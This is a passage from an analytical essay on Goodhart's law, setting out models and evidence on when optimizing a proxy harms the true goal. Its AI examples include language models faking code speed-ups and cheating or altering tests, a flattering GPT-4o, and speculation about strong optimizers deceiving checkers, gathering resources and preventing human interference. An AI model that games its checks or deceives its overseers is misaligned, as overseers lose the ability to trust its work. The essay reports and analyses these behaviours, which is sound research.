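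El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so a simple check would not reveal a problem. But the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, and as the threshold rises, the expected goal falls without limit.

They also simulate a recommendation program whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The setting with the highest proxy score produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best setting produced 56,539.

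*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from these results that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Such systems have to serve goals that nobody can write down, so the proxy leaves many things unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. Nobody can measure the tail of the error distribution either, so nobody can predict when further optimization will start to make outcomes worse.

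We can't predict the point at which optimizing a proxy starts to reduce the goal, but that doesn't mean we should expect a decline by default. The theorems cover particular families of distributions and don't establish which family real systems belong to. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example also shows that when the error depends on the goal, comparing their tails is not enough to determine whether the proxy holds.

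A little direct evidence about tails comes from Kwa and colleagues, who scored 16,000 answers from a language model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normal. A normal distribution is light-tailed, which suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too. If those errors were also independent of the goal, over-optimization shouldn't occur, yet Gao and colleagues had measured it in OpenAI's reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, although OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

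### Limits on how far a policy may move

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the usual penalty on KL divergence can't guarantee good results when the error is heavy-tailed.

The example from the table shows why. Suppose a new model behaves exactly like the old one, except that it draws one answer in a thousand from those that score above 10,000. The average score rises by about 20, performance on the true goal hardly changes, and the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. Extreme scores are rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but the penalty for drawing them stays small because it grows with the logarithm of their rarity, while the reward grows with the score itself.

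This result proves that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues used a method for attacking language models to search for strings of text that Starling scores highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats to the penalty but raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

A different measure of distance does provide a guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence,

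χ² = E[π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and the average is over the new policy's behavior. It uses the ratio of probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm, so it charges far more for making rare behavior common. In the example above, it is about 100,000.

If the proxy has a correlation of r with the goal under the starting policy, and we measure both gains in standard deviations, then

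gain in goal ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If a proxy has normally distributed scores and correlates with the goal at r = 0.8, keeping the top quarter of options gives χ² = 3 and raises the proxy by 1.27 standard deviations, so the goal must rise by at least 0.29 standard deviations. Keeping the top tenth gives χ² = 9, and the lower bound on the goal's rise falls just below zero. If the goal and proxy were jointly normal, keeping the top tenth would raise the goal by 1.4 standard deviations.

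The guarantee requires no assumptions about tails or independence, which makes it more useful than the earlier theorems, but it holds only under quite weak optimization. Under stronger optimization, the proxy may still work, but its correlation with the goal no longer guarantees that it will.

### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies omit things people value, as when a school measures exam scores and ignores curiosity. An error term describes such omissions poorly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead models the state of the world as several features that people value, with limited resources preventing anyone from maximizing all of them. The proxy includes only some of these features.

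Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, restates their results and gives a simple example. Let x be happiness and y beauty. The true goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources allow only states where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If we start at (2, 2), one possible path looks like this:

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
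| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first there are unused resources, so x can rise without any loss of y. Once they run out, the loss of y outweighs each further gain in x, so the true goal peaks and then falls. It ends at 4.25, still above its starting value of 4, so there is over-optimization without reversal. If we start at (3, 3) instead, the true goal starts at 6 and again ends at 4.25, which is a reversal. The best possible state is about (3.32, 3.32), where the true goal is 6.64.

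Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimizing such a proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a better score.

They also identify a condition, called compactness, under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. It roughly means that pushing any feature far enough in either direction will either exhaust the available resources or make the true goal fall below any given level. Neth's example satisfies this condition. If beauty could fall to −100, maximizing happiness (x) would raise it only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the true goal would drop to about −96.

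Neth has two objections to using this result to explain why proxies fail. First, the theorem guarantees terrible outcomes only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and often none can. In his example, the floor at zero limits the damage. Second, compactness rules out any true goal with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get.

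He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that maximizes the true goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's.

Minimal Balance implies a shortfall, because the optimizer drives all the omitted features to their minimum and the best state never has all of them there. Actual Balance implies a reversal. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. The best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than the 6 at (3, 3) but more than the 4 at the other starting point.

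Actual Balance is plausible for many things people value. A research department that counts publications, to use one of Neth's examples, probably can't compensate for papers with no significance by publishing more of them. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The argument depends mostly on the theorem that the optimizer will reduce every omitted feature to its minimum, which assumes that lowering any feature always frees resources for the others.

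The assumption that improving a proxy means sacrificing other goals often fails. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to let workers sleep, because exhausted workers produce less. Engineers can also remove a trade-off by restricting the search. AutoTVM, for example, searches only through correct programs, so it can't trade correctness for speed.

Neth also points out that the theorem describes only the end state of the optimization, not how long it takes to get there. Other forces may keep the omitted features from reaching their minimum, though he thinks relying on that would be unwise.

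### Whether the system was already well tuned

The two starting points in Neth's example illustrate an argument by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment. He argues that randomly built systems rarely show the Goodhart effect, while systems that someone has already tuned to a trade-off frontier do. A system is on the frontier if nobody can improve one feature without making another worse. Below the frontier, optimizing one feature need not make any other worse at first.

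Neth's example supports the direction of this argument, but not the word "rarely". Fully optimizing x lowers the true goal from every starting point on the frontier except the two end points, where happiness or beauty is already zero and the true goal stays at 4.25. If we pick the starting point uniformly from all possible states, the true goal falls in about 42% of cases and rises in 58%. Weaker optimization would look better still, because x can rise for a while from any point below the frontier without reducing y.

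This may help explain the contrast between some of the engineering cases. Drela started from an airfoil he had already designed carefully for a range of conditions, so reducing drag at one condition mostly required worse performance at the others. A badly written program, by contrast, may waste time in ways that benefit nobody, and optimizing it for speed can remove that waste without harming anything else.

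The argument is less reassuring for institutions and ecosystems, because many have had a long time to reach a balance. A proxy may work well on a neglected problem and then fail once others have made the easy improvements.

### Sampling environments at random

None of these theorems shows how often proxies fail. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by generating environments and proxies at random.

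Each environment had a limited number of states, and an agent moved between them by choosing actions. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a few of them with a cliff along the edge. Others were branching trees or random networks of up to 512 states. In most cases, Karwowski and colleagues gave each state a random reward, which served as the true goal. They then drew a second random reward and mixed the two in different proportions to create ten proxies, ranging from nearly perfect to almost unrelated to the goal.

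Each of 30,400 experiments optimized a proxy at 27 strengths, the strongest of which produced a nearly optimal policy for that proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as optimization became stronger.

The paper concludes that the effect is common but not universal. In about four fifths of the experiments, the true reward did not fall, even though many of the proxies were poor. In the other 19.3%, over-optimization lowered the true reward, but some of those agents may still have performed much better than at the start.

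But the percentage depends heavily on the range of mixtures sampled, and every proxy except the worst contained part of the true reward by construction. Nobody knows which mixture resembles the proxies people use. The environments were also tiny compared with the situations a chatbot or a company faces, so the optimizer had few strange policies to find.

### Why the true reward turns around

Karwowski and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat sides. Any reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's reward is higher the further its point lies in that direction.

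Suppose we start in the southwest corner of a room, and let x and y be how many meters east and north of that corner we are. A diagonal wall runs along x + y = 10, and another wall runs along y = 8. We want to go as far east as possible, so the true goal is x, but the proxy is x + 2y.

The fastest way to raise this proxy is to walk roughly north-northeast, which also takes us east. At (3.3, 6.7) we hit the diagonal wall. Moving northwest along the wall still raises the proxy, so we continue to the corner at (2, 8) and lose some of our eastward progress. The true goal rises from 0 to 3.3 and then falls to 2.

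A slightly better proxy can avoid this. With 2x + y, we hit the wall at (6.7, 3.3), then slide southeast to (10, 0), the best point in the room. The angle between this proxy and the goal is 27 degrees, compared with 63 degrees for the previous one. The outcome jumps from one corner to another at 45 degrees.

In larger environments, the optimizer hits many walls and may start losing true reward at any of them. The proxy also rises more slowly after each wall, because the path bends further from its original direction. Karwowski and colleagues infer that losses become more likely as optimization gets stronger.

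They derive a stopping rule from this. If we know that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, we should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in its own best direction. Continuing past that point would make some goal within that angle worse.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but agents lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. In the room, for example, the rule stops us at the wall even with the good proxy, 2x + y. The true goal is 6.7 there, and continuing would have raised it to 10. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, which may be hard to get when the goal is hard to measure.

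### Reverse Goodhart

Strong optimization can also help more than the proxy suggests. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in AI alignment, calls such combinations of proxy and goal "reverse Goodhart" pairs. For any proxy U that fails to serve a goal V, we can construct one by defining a mirror-image goal:

V′ = 2U − V

If V falls short of the proxy by some amount, V′ exceeds it by the same amount.

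| Proxy U | Goal V | Mirror-image goal V′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

The proxy is equally close to both goals, and someone who had seen only the first two rows couldn't tell the goals apart. So we can't infer which way a proxy will fail just from knowing that it is inexact. A pessimist needs a further reason to expect V instead of V′.

Neth's conditions provide such a reason. People usually want a balance of several things, and extreme amounts of one rarely make up for having none of another. People's overall wishes seem rarely to resemble V′, which rewards extremes even more than the proxy does, but such goals may be more common in engineering. For example, a company that minimizes a program's running time may find that a very fast program also makes new products possible, a benefit that running time doesn't measure.

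### Which version of the claim the models support

In the normal model, any positively correlated proxy keeps helping however strongly we optimize it, so the claim that every proxy fails at some strength is false there. The trade-off model supports the narrower claim that a proxy eventually fails if it omits something important, the optimizer can sacrifice that thing for a better score, and nothing stops the optimizer from doing so. This failure is a shortfall if only Minimal Balance holds and a reversal if Actual Balance holds too.

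Only the sampled environments give a failure rate relevant to whether most conceivable proxies fail. Most proxies there showed no decline, even under the strongest optimization, which came so close to the maximum that a more powerful optimizer would have changed little. This counts against the claim for small environments and proxies that partly contain the goal. Marklund and colleagues reach a far more pessimistic conclusion with a different model, so the answer depends on what one samples.

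None of the models directly supports the claim that most proxies in use fail. Applying the models would require measuring how a real proxy's errors depend on the goal, which omitted features the optimizer can sacrifice, and how much slack the system has. The tests on Starling do a small part of this, but they cover only the tail of the scores.

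## Whether weak optimization, narrow range or correction explains the successes

Pessimists can attribute the engineering successes to weak optimization, to a search that stayed within the range where the proxy was valid, or to people repeatedly correcting the results. A good explanation should also distinguish the successes from the failures.

| Proxy | True goal | Measure of strength | What happened as strength rose | Range of validity | Checks on the goal | Could the optimizer influence the scorer? |
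| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | Few errors on new data | Closeness of fit, training time | Usually better results, even with a perfect fit; some late declines | New data from the same source | During training, on held-out data | No |
| Predicted running time | Fast, correct code | Versions scored | Faster code, then a plateau; fake speed-ups when language models wrote the code | Code like the code already timed | Every round, by timing | AutoTVM no, language models yes |
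| Evaluation of chess and Go positions | Winning | Positions examined per move | Stronger play with diminishing returns, though trained attackers still beat KataGo | Positions that ordinary play produces | Between versions, by playing games | No, but opponents could exploit its errors |
| Computed drag; wire length | Efficient aircraft; fast chips | Shape parameters; proxy score reached | Reversal for an airfoil with one design condition; little relation to chip timing | Flight conditions in the calculation; final wire length more than timing | After each run for airfoils, late in the design for chips | No |
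| Translation probability | Accurate, natural translations | Beam width, up to exhaustive search | Better, then worse, then about half of them empty | Translations of similar length | In tests, not for each sentence | No |
| Reward-model scores; automatic tests | Helpful answers; working software | KL divergence; number of attempts | Better, then worse; slightly more cheating with more attempts | Answers like those people compared; cases the tests cover | Between training rounds, by people | Yes, through what it wrote, and sometimes by changing the tests |

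### Weak optimization

If weak optimization explains the successes, proxies should do worse when search is stronger. Machine translation fits this prediction well, because the proxy that worked with a beam of 10 failed under exhaustive search. Reward models fit too, since the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger.

Weak optimization is a poor explanation for the success in chess. Stockfish is already far stronger than any human, and giving it more time still improves its play or, at worst, makes no difference. Proxies can also fail without much search, since GPT-5.5 wrote its fake ReLU kernel within five attempts.

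Stockfish's search is weak compared with that of a program that could solve chess completely, so a pessimist can attribute its success to weak optimization. But a pessimist could say the same about any success. One defender of Goodhart's law, commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem*, writes that nobody has found a counterexample outside the law's "built in exceptions", which are proxies sufficiently close to the goal and proxies that agents gain little by optimizing. If the only evidence that a proxy was close enough, or that the optimization was weak, is that the proxy kept working, no observation could count against the law.

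A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *All I know is Goodhart*, gives an example of how this goes wrong. The true goal is x + 2y and the proxy is x. At the start, x = 2 and y = 10, so the goal is 22. Both quantities draw on the same resources, and their sum can't exceed 20. Raising x to 10 raises the goal to 30. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one, and at x = 20 the goal has fallen to 20, below its starting value.

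Now suppose the resources allow a sum of 40 instead. Raising x to 20 then raises the goal to 40, and the decline begins only at x = 30. Someone who calls optimization "strong" when it does damage would call the same move to x = 20 strong in the first case and weak in the second. If we measure strength by x instead, we learn that the proxy works up to x = 10 in the first case and up to x = 30 in the second.

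Karwowski and colleagues measured optimization pressure separately from proxy failure in their random environments. They gave each agent a bonus for behaving randomly, weighted by a number α, and defined the pressure as e^(−α). As α approaches 0, the agent pursues the proxy more single-mindedly and the pressure approaches 1. They chose the pressure levels without reference to the true reward, then recorded whether the true reward fell.

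Measures of optimization strength can disagree even when they don't depend on the outcome. Suppose we measure a translation search by KL divergence, as researchers do for reward models, relative to a program that samples each token according to its probability. A search that always returns the translation y then has a KL divergence of −log P(y). In the earlier example with 40 tokens, this is 6.9 nats for the empty translation and 8.9 for the correct one, so the exhaustive search that returns the empty translation is weaker than the narrow search that returns a good one. The most probable output always has the smallest divergence of any single output. So even the best case for the weak-optimization reply depends on measuring strength by how thorough the search is.

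Best-of-n selection is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method as suitable only for small amounts of optimization, as measured by KL divergence, even though picking the best of thousands of answers sounds like a lot.

The weak-optimization reply becomes testable once someone names a measure of optimization and the level at which the decline should begin, before looking at the goal. Gao and colleagues came close to this when they checked their fitted curve at much larger values of n. Early models of game search implied a decline within a few moves of depth, but chess programs don't show it. A pessimist can still expect a decline at some much greater strength, but the successes so far are only compatible with that expectation and don't support it.

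### Narrow tasks and narrow actions

Critics who attribute a success to "narrow range" often don't distinguish between a narrow task, where people want one limited thing, and narrow actions, where the optimizer can change only a few things. Either can occur without the other.

Limiting what the optimizer can do seems to matter more than narrowing the task. Replacing negative numbers with zero is a very narrow programming task, but GPT-5.5 cheated on it because it could write any code. Predicting the next token of almost any text is an extremely broad task, but SGD can only adjust the network's parameters, and training loss has been a good proxy.

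Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* explains why with the story of a Soviet factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. If the factory uses this number only to decide how many machines to buy, the proxy works, because in this simple model more machines affect the value of the output only by producing more nails. If it also uses the number to choose the shape of the mould, it will choose one that makes many tiny, useless nails. A proxy works when an action affects the goal only by changing the proxy, and can fail when the action also affects the goal in other ways.

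The program versions AutoTVM compares all compute the same result, so they differ mainly in speed. Chip placement can involve a trade-off, because reducing the total wire length can lengthen the slowest path.

The last column of the table also suggests that influence over the scorer is dangerous but isn't the only cause of failure. Exploits appeared wherever language models could write something that got around a test. Drela's program couldn't change the airflow simulation and exhaustive search couldn't change the translation model, yet both produced reversals. Limiting an optimizer to a small set of actions doesn't protect against failure if one of them is bad but scores well. The empty translation, for example, was only one of an astronomical number of possible strings.

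In a comment on his *Why Agent Foundations*, Wentworth states the narrow-range reply generally: "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation." A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, as the 2ε bound shows. Problems arise when the search reaches situations where nobody has compared the proxy with the goal. KataGo's rings of stones and Drela's bumps fit this description quite well.

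A narrow range explains the success in image classification less well. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a test on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data made to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When researchers trained the important network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over between datasets in this way, so ImageNet scores were valid over a wide range for ranking designs but only a narrow one for predicting accuracy. Nobody knew the ranking would hold when researchers began competing on ImageNet, and it held even though they had left the range where anyone had checked the proxy.

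The range in which a proxy is known to work can also shrink. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) considers this problem for scores that rate how well an AI system explains its answers. If researchers find that a score tracks quality in today's systems, developers may then build new systems mainly to raise that score. Once these replace the systems that the researchers checked, nobody can be sure the score still tracks quality. Learned translation metrics have this problem, since some translation systems now optimize similar metrics.

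### Three kinds of correction

Correction is most reliable when the optimization loop includes an automatic measurement. AutoTVM times its candidate programs and returns the fastest, without needing an engineer to check them. Trust-region methods and early stopping work similarly. This kind of correction requires that a machine can measure the goal, or something close to it, easily and often.

Airfoil design depends on a person noticing problems, as Drela did with the bumps. Outside engineers likewise noticed that the CUDA speed-ups were fake.

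People can also replace the proxy between projects. Translation researchers have done this several times, and chatbot developers do it when they retrain their reward models. Neth argues that replacing AI benchmarks once systems beat them is a reasonable way to update an imperfect proxy, though critics call it moving the goalposts.

Chess programs depend least on correction during use. A program can play a whole game, examining millions of positions per move, while nobody checks its evaluations. Developers improved the evaluation function beforehand by playing versions against each other, so correction helps explain how the function became good, but not why it remains reliable under so much search.

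The three kinds need different amounts of knowledge about the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a method that keeps changing the proxy so that it includes the features to which the goal is currently most and least sensitive. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the goal, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Stopping when things get worse requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to know, because the damage may appear late or have another cause.

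In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth accepts that people in most technical fields succeed by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. But he argues that people can fail to see what goes wrong. He imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers remove the messages, so the program fails silently and the customers are no better off. In a real example, leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to appear, so no short laboratory test could have revealed it.

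Wentworth thinks RLHF resembles the executive's scheme, because training on human judgments removes the faults that people notice and leaves those they overlook. The flattering version of GPT-4o partly supports him, since OpenAI's usual checks missed the fault, but it stayed hidden for only a few days. KataGo's weakness stayed hidden for years, although no one had trained the program to please a human judge.

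### Whether correction counts for or against proxies

A pessimist can argue that a proxy which needs correction wasn't good enough alone, but an optimist can reply that competent people never use proxies alone, so a theory about uncorrected proxies applies to almost no real cases.

Both sides are right, but about different claims. One claim is that a fixed proxy fails when nobody checks it, and each necessary correction is evidence for that. Abel and Reineke cite a reversal in which compilers made programs slower because they relied on inaccurate cost models. The other claim is about proxies as people use them. Checks are part of that use, so the optimist can count AutoTVM as a success.

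AutoTVM times as few as one in a thousand of the versions that its model scores. In Ansor, the programs that the cost model rated fastest included far more of the truly fastest ones than a random choice would. So the proxy did most of the search, and timing prevented bad choices. The combination works because the proxy is quick to compute and timing is accurate.

Neth's way of measuring loss leads to a similar view. He defines the ideal loss as the goal's best achievable value minus its value at the proxy's optimum, and argues that measuring and maximizing the goal itself is worthwhile only if doing so sacrifices no more value than the ideal loss. For compilers, timing every version is impractical, but engineers can time only the few versions the proxy rates highest, which can remove most of the loss.

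John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that optimizing an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, and that the two diverge unless the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure. They call any such divergence "proxy failure", even if it isn't a reversal. On this view, optimizing a proxy works in systems that correct for this pressure well.

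The theory is plausible for compilers, where the timer is an obvious counterweight. But it risks the same circularity as attributing every success to weak optimization, because someone can always suppose that a working proxy has a counterweight. To test the theory, we have to identify the counterweight first and then see what happens without it. Gao and colleagues did this for reward models. They ran the optimization without retraining the reward model or asking people to rate new answers, and the true reward fell. In ordinary chess, it is hard to identify a counterweight to remove.

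### Selection among proxies

A fourth explanation is that engineers discard proxies that fail. Suppose only one proxy in twenty still works under strong optimization, and each team keeps trying proxies until it finds one that does. Every finished project then uses a working proxy, although 95% of the candidates failed. To estimate the failure rate, we would need to know how many proxies each team abandoned, and nobody seems to have recorded this systematically.

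Researchers reject some failed proxies in published papers. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that simple tricks can raise scores for explanations of a language model's answers, sometimes almost to the maximum, without making the explanations more faithful. The paper concludes that these metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks, and adds that developing a useful metric often takes several rounds of proposals and criticism. A survey of the benchmarks in use ten years from now would probably omit those that failed this way.

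Selection explains the successes without contradicting the claim that most conceivable proxies fail. A commenter on Armstrong's post about reverse Goodhart argues that if we know only that a proxy correlated with the goal in the past, the chance that it still works near the optimum is virtually zero, but that any further information can change this. Engineers usually have further information. They knew from geometry that a wire can't be shorter than its rectangle estimate before anyone optimized a layout, and they could test an evaluation function by playing games. We have more reason to trust a proxy in new situations if it was chosen for a known reason than if it just happened to survive.

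According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine-learning benchmarks grew out of common sense and intuition, and their success was mostly "sheer luck". If that is right, ImageNet's decade of reliable rankings is weak evidence that the next benchmark will rank models reliably. But later tests suggest an explanation other than luck. The ranking of network designs on ImageNet also holds on ImageNot, so it probably reflects real differences between the designs.

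People can discard only the proxies they have seen fail, so selection gives reason to expect that the surviving proxies work at the optimization strengths people have tried, but not at greater ones. For years, people kept using model probability as a proxy because it worked with narrow beam search. Exhaustive search then showed how badly it could fail.

### Selection among reports

Published failures aren't a fairer sample. John and colleagues list about two dozen examples, from bounties on dead cobras to peacocks' tails, and in the last column of their table they cite who claimed each failure. Listing only failures is reasonable in a paper about how proxies fail, but it can't show how often they fail.

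Experiments can have the same problem, because researchers who want to study a failure have good reason to build a proxy that produces one. Karwowski and colleagues mention earlier work in which most of the proxy rewards that researchers built by hand for several environments led to reward hacking. When Karwowski and colleagues instead generated proxies at random, the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments. The comparison is rough because the environments also differed, and neither set of proxies resembles the ones engineers choose.

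Some of the failures people cite don't happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reasonably count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* goes further and calls today's neural networks a straightforward example. The commenter claims that a network with far more parameters than data points would most likely do terribly on new data, but such networks were already doing well on new data in everyday use.

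The six cases in the table share a bias in the other direction. In each case, researchers could measure the goal, or a good substitute for it, after the fact, and such measurements make correction easier. Proxies for goals that nobody can measure, such as a society's wellbeing, may fail more often, and their failures would be harder to document.

A fairer sample would list proxies when people adopt them, before anyone knows the results, then record how hard people optimized each one and what happened to the goal. Among the engineering cases, the study of Kaggle competitions probably comes closest, because it covered many competitions instead of a few notorious ones. It found little over-optimization, but the private test data came from the same source as the public data, so the study covers only the easiest kind of generalization.

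## What past success implies for much stronger optimizers

Even a fair sample of proxies would cover only the optimizers people have built so far, and Goodhart pessimists worry mainly about much stronger AI systems. How much a proxy's success with one optimizer tells us about a much stronger one depends on the strength at which we originally expected proxies to fail.

### Surviving four steps out of twelve

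Suppose we measure optimization strength by the number of candidates searched, and increase that number tenfold in each of twelve steps. Before any test, we think there is a 20% chance that a certain proxy never fails in those twelve steps. We divide the remaining 80% equally among the steps, so the chance that failure begins at any given step is about 6.7%.

We then see the proxy work at the first four steps. That rules out four possible failure points, which together had a probability of 26.7%. The chance that the proxy never fails is now

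0.2 / (1 − 0.267) ≈ 0.27

The proxy has kept working through a ten-thousandfold increase in search, but our confidence in it has risen only from 20% to 27%. If it continued to work, our confidence would reach 43% after a total of eight tenfold increases and 75% after eleven.

Other starting assumptions lead to very different conclusions from the same four successes:

| Initial chance of never failing | If it fails, when? | Chance of never failing after four successes | Chance of failing in the next four steps |
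| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Any step, equally likely | 27% | 36% |
| 50% | Any step, equally likely | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | Each step half as likely as the one before | 80% | 19% |
| 20% | Steps 5 to 12, equally likely | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | Steps 9 to 12, equally likely | 20% | 0% |

In the third row, bad proxies usually fail early, so a proxy that gets through four steps is probably good. In the last two rows, failure requires something that weak optimizers can't do, such as deceiving the people who check the results, so four successes are no evidence about whether the proxy will eventually fail.

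Evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if they predict different results. "Never fails" and "fails at step 9" both predict success at the first four steps, so no amount of testing at those steps can favor one over the other. Testing a thousand proxies at those steps would show how many fail early, but not whether the rest would fail at step 9.

Tests with weak optimizers are more useful when the hypotheses imply differently shaped curves. In the earlier best-of-n example, the true reward peaked at about 150 answers. With 16 answers it was 0.90, but without the downward bend it would have been about 1.4, so careful measurements would have revealed the bend well before the peak. There was less warning in machine translation, where the success of narrow beams did not suggest that the most probable translation was often empty.

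The calculation also assumes that a stronger optimizer does more of the same kind of search. A language model that can write any code, for example, can cheat in ways AutoTVM can't. Four successful steps with one kind of optimizer may therefore be weak evidence about even the first step with another.

### A race between capability and learned values

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, full optimization drives every feature the proxy omits to its minimum. Whether the result is worse than the starting point depends on further conditions, such as Neth's Actual Balance. Optimists can also dispute the assumption that an optimizer can vary each feature separately.

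Suppose a program recommends posts on a social network. Its proxy covers advertising revenue and engagement but omits variety and community wellbeing, which people also care about. The theorem predicts that the program will sacrifice variety and wellbeing. In practice, the program can only choose which posts to show, and each choice affects several features at once. If it makes users miserable, it may lose them and the revenue they bring.

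On this view, it is hard to get some of the things people value without the others. Doing so takes capability, and it gets harder as the proxy covers more of those things. Each level of capability therefore has a tolerable proxy error, below which optimizing the proxy still gives good results, and this tolerable error shrinks as systems become more capable. But more capable systems may also be better at learning what people want, which would shrink the proxy's error too. The outcome depends on which error shrinks faster.

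In this invented example, the tolerable error halves with each generation of AI systems. The proxy's error falls by 60% per generation if learning is fast and by 30% if it is slow.

| Generation | Tolerable error | Proxy error, fast learning | Proxy error, slow learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

With slow learning, the proxy becomes more accurate with each generation but still fails in the third. Someone who had seen only the first two generations would have found both proxies safe, although the margin's fall from 6 to 1 (last column) would have been a warning to anyone who could measure it.

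Nobody can measure either curve yet. Markets might provide some evidence, because companies already optimize hard for profit, customer ratings and professional reviews. If the air conditioners they sell are very different from what buyers who understood the product would want, then the tolerable error is already small for optimizers as strong as today's companies. It also matters whether people can judge how satisfied they should be with a finished task, since value learning relies on such judgments.

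One objection to this model is that an optimizer can cause harm by setting the omitted features to whatever values make a high score easiest to reach and keep, even if those aren't the worst values. For many goals, that could mean gathering resources and preventing people from interfering. A correlation between revenue and happy users gives little protection if the easiest way to secure the revenue doesn't involve the users.

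Critics also argue that the curves could go wrong in more ways than they could go right, so optimists carry the burden of proof. The overfitting parody shows why this counting argument is weak without an account of which curves are likely.

The race model assumes that a system trained on a proxy will pursue that proxy, so it leaves out cases where AI goes wrong because it learned some other goal in training.

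### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues formalize the pessimistic view. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score. That score depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

One argument places the threshold for catastrophe between the performance levels of two hypothetical robots. The first, controlled by an untrained neural network, would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The second, a superintelligent robot that skillfully maximizes a random scoring rule, might change the world beyond recognition.

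Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true goal that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let q be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the chance that any given outcome is attainable, and V the required probability of a safe result. The proxy then needs at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

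bits of information.

Suppose we send a friend out to dinner in a city where one restaurant in a hundred is good, and each restaurant has a 1% chance of a free table tonight. We want a 90% chance that our friend has a good dinner. The expression in square brackets is then about 5.5 bits, roughly the information needed to pick out one good restaurant. Since we don't know which restaurants will have a table, we need a list of about a hundred good ones, which brings the total to about 550 bits.

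Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI system that runs a company's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes of data, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

By their own formula, this estimate may be much too high. The expression in square brackets counts only the bits needed to find some safe future, whereas describing one exact future might take terabytes. If one future in a million is safe and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, a 90% chance of safety requires about 2.2 gigabytes. Language models train on thousands of times as much text, although only part of it is informative about what people want. Nobody knows how rare safe futures are, and if they are astronomically rarer than one in a million, the requirement could still be prohibitive.

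### Testing the independence assumption

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so you learn nothing about the others from knowing that one is good. This is clearly false of human preferences, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes within a category are equally good, and different categories remain independent. The theorem then depends on the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a category.

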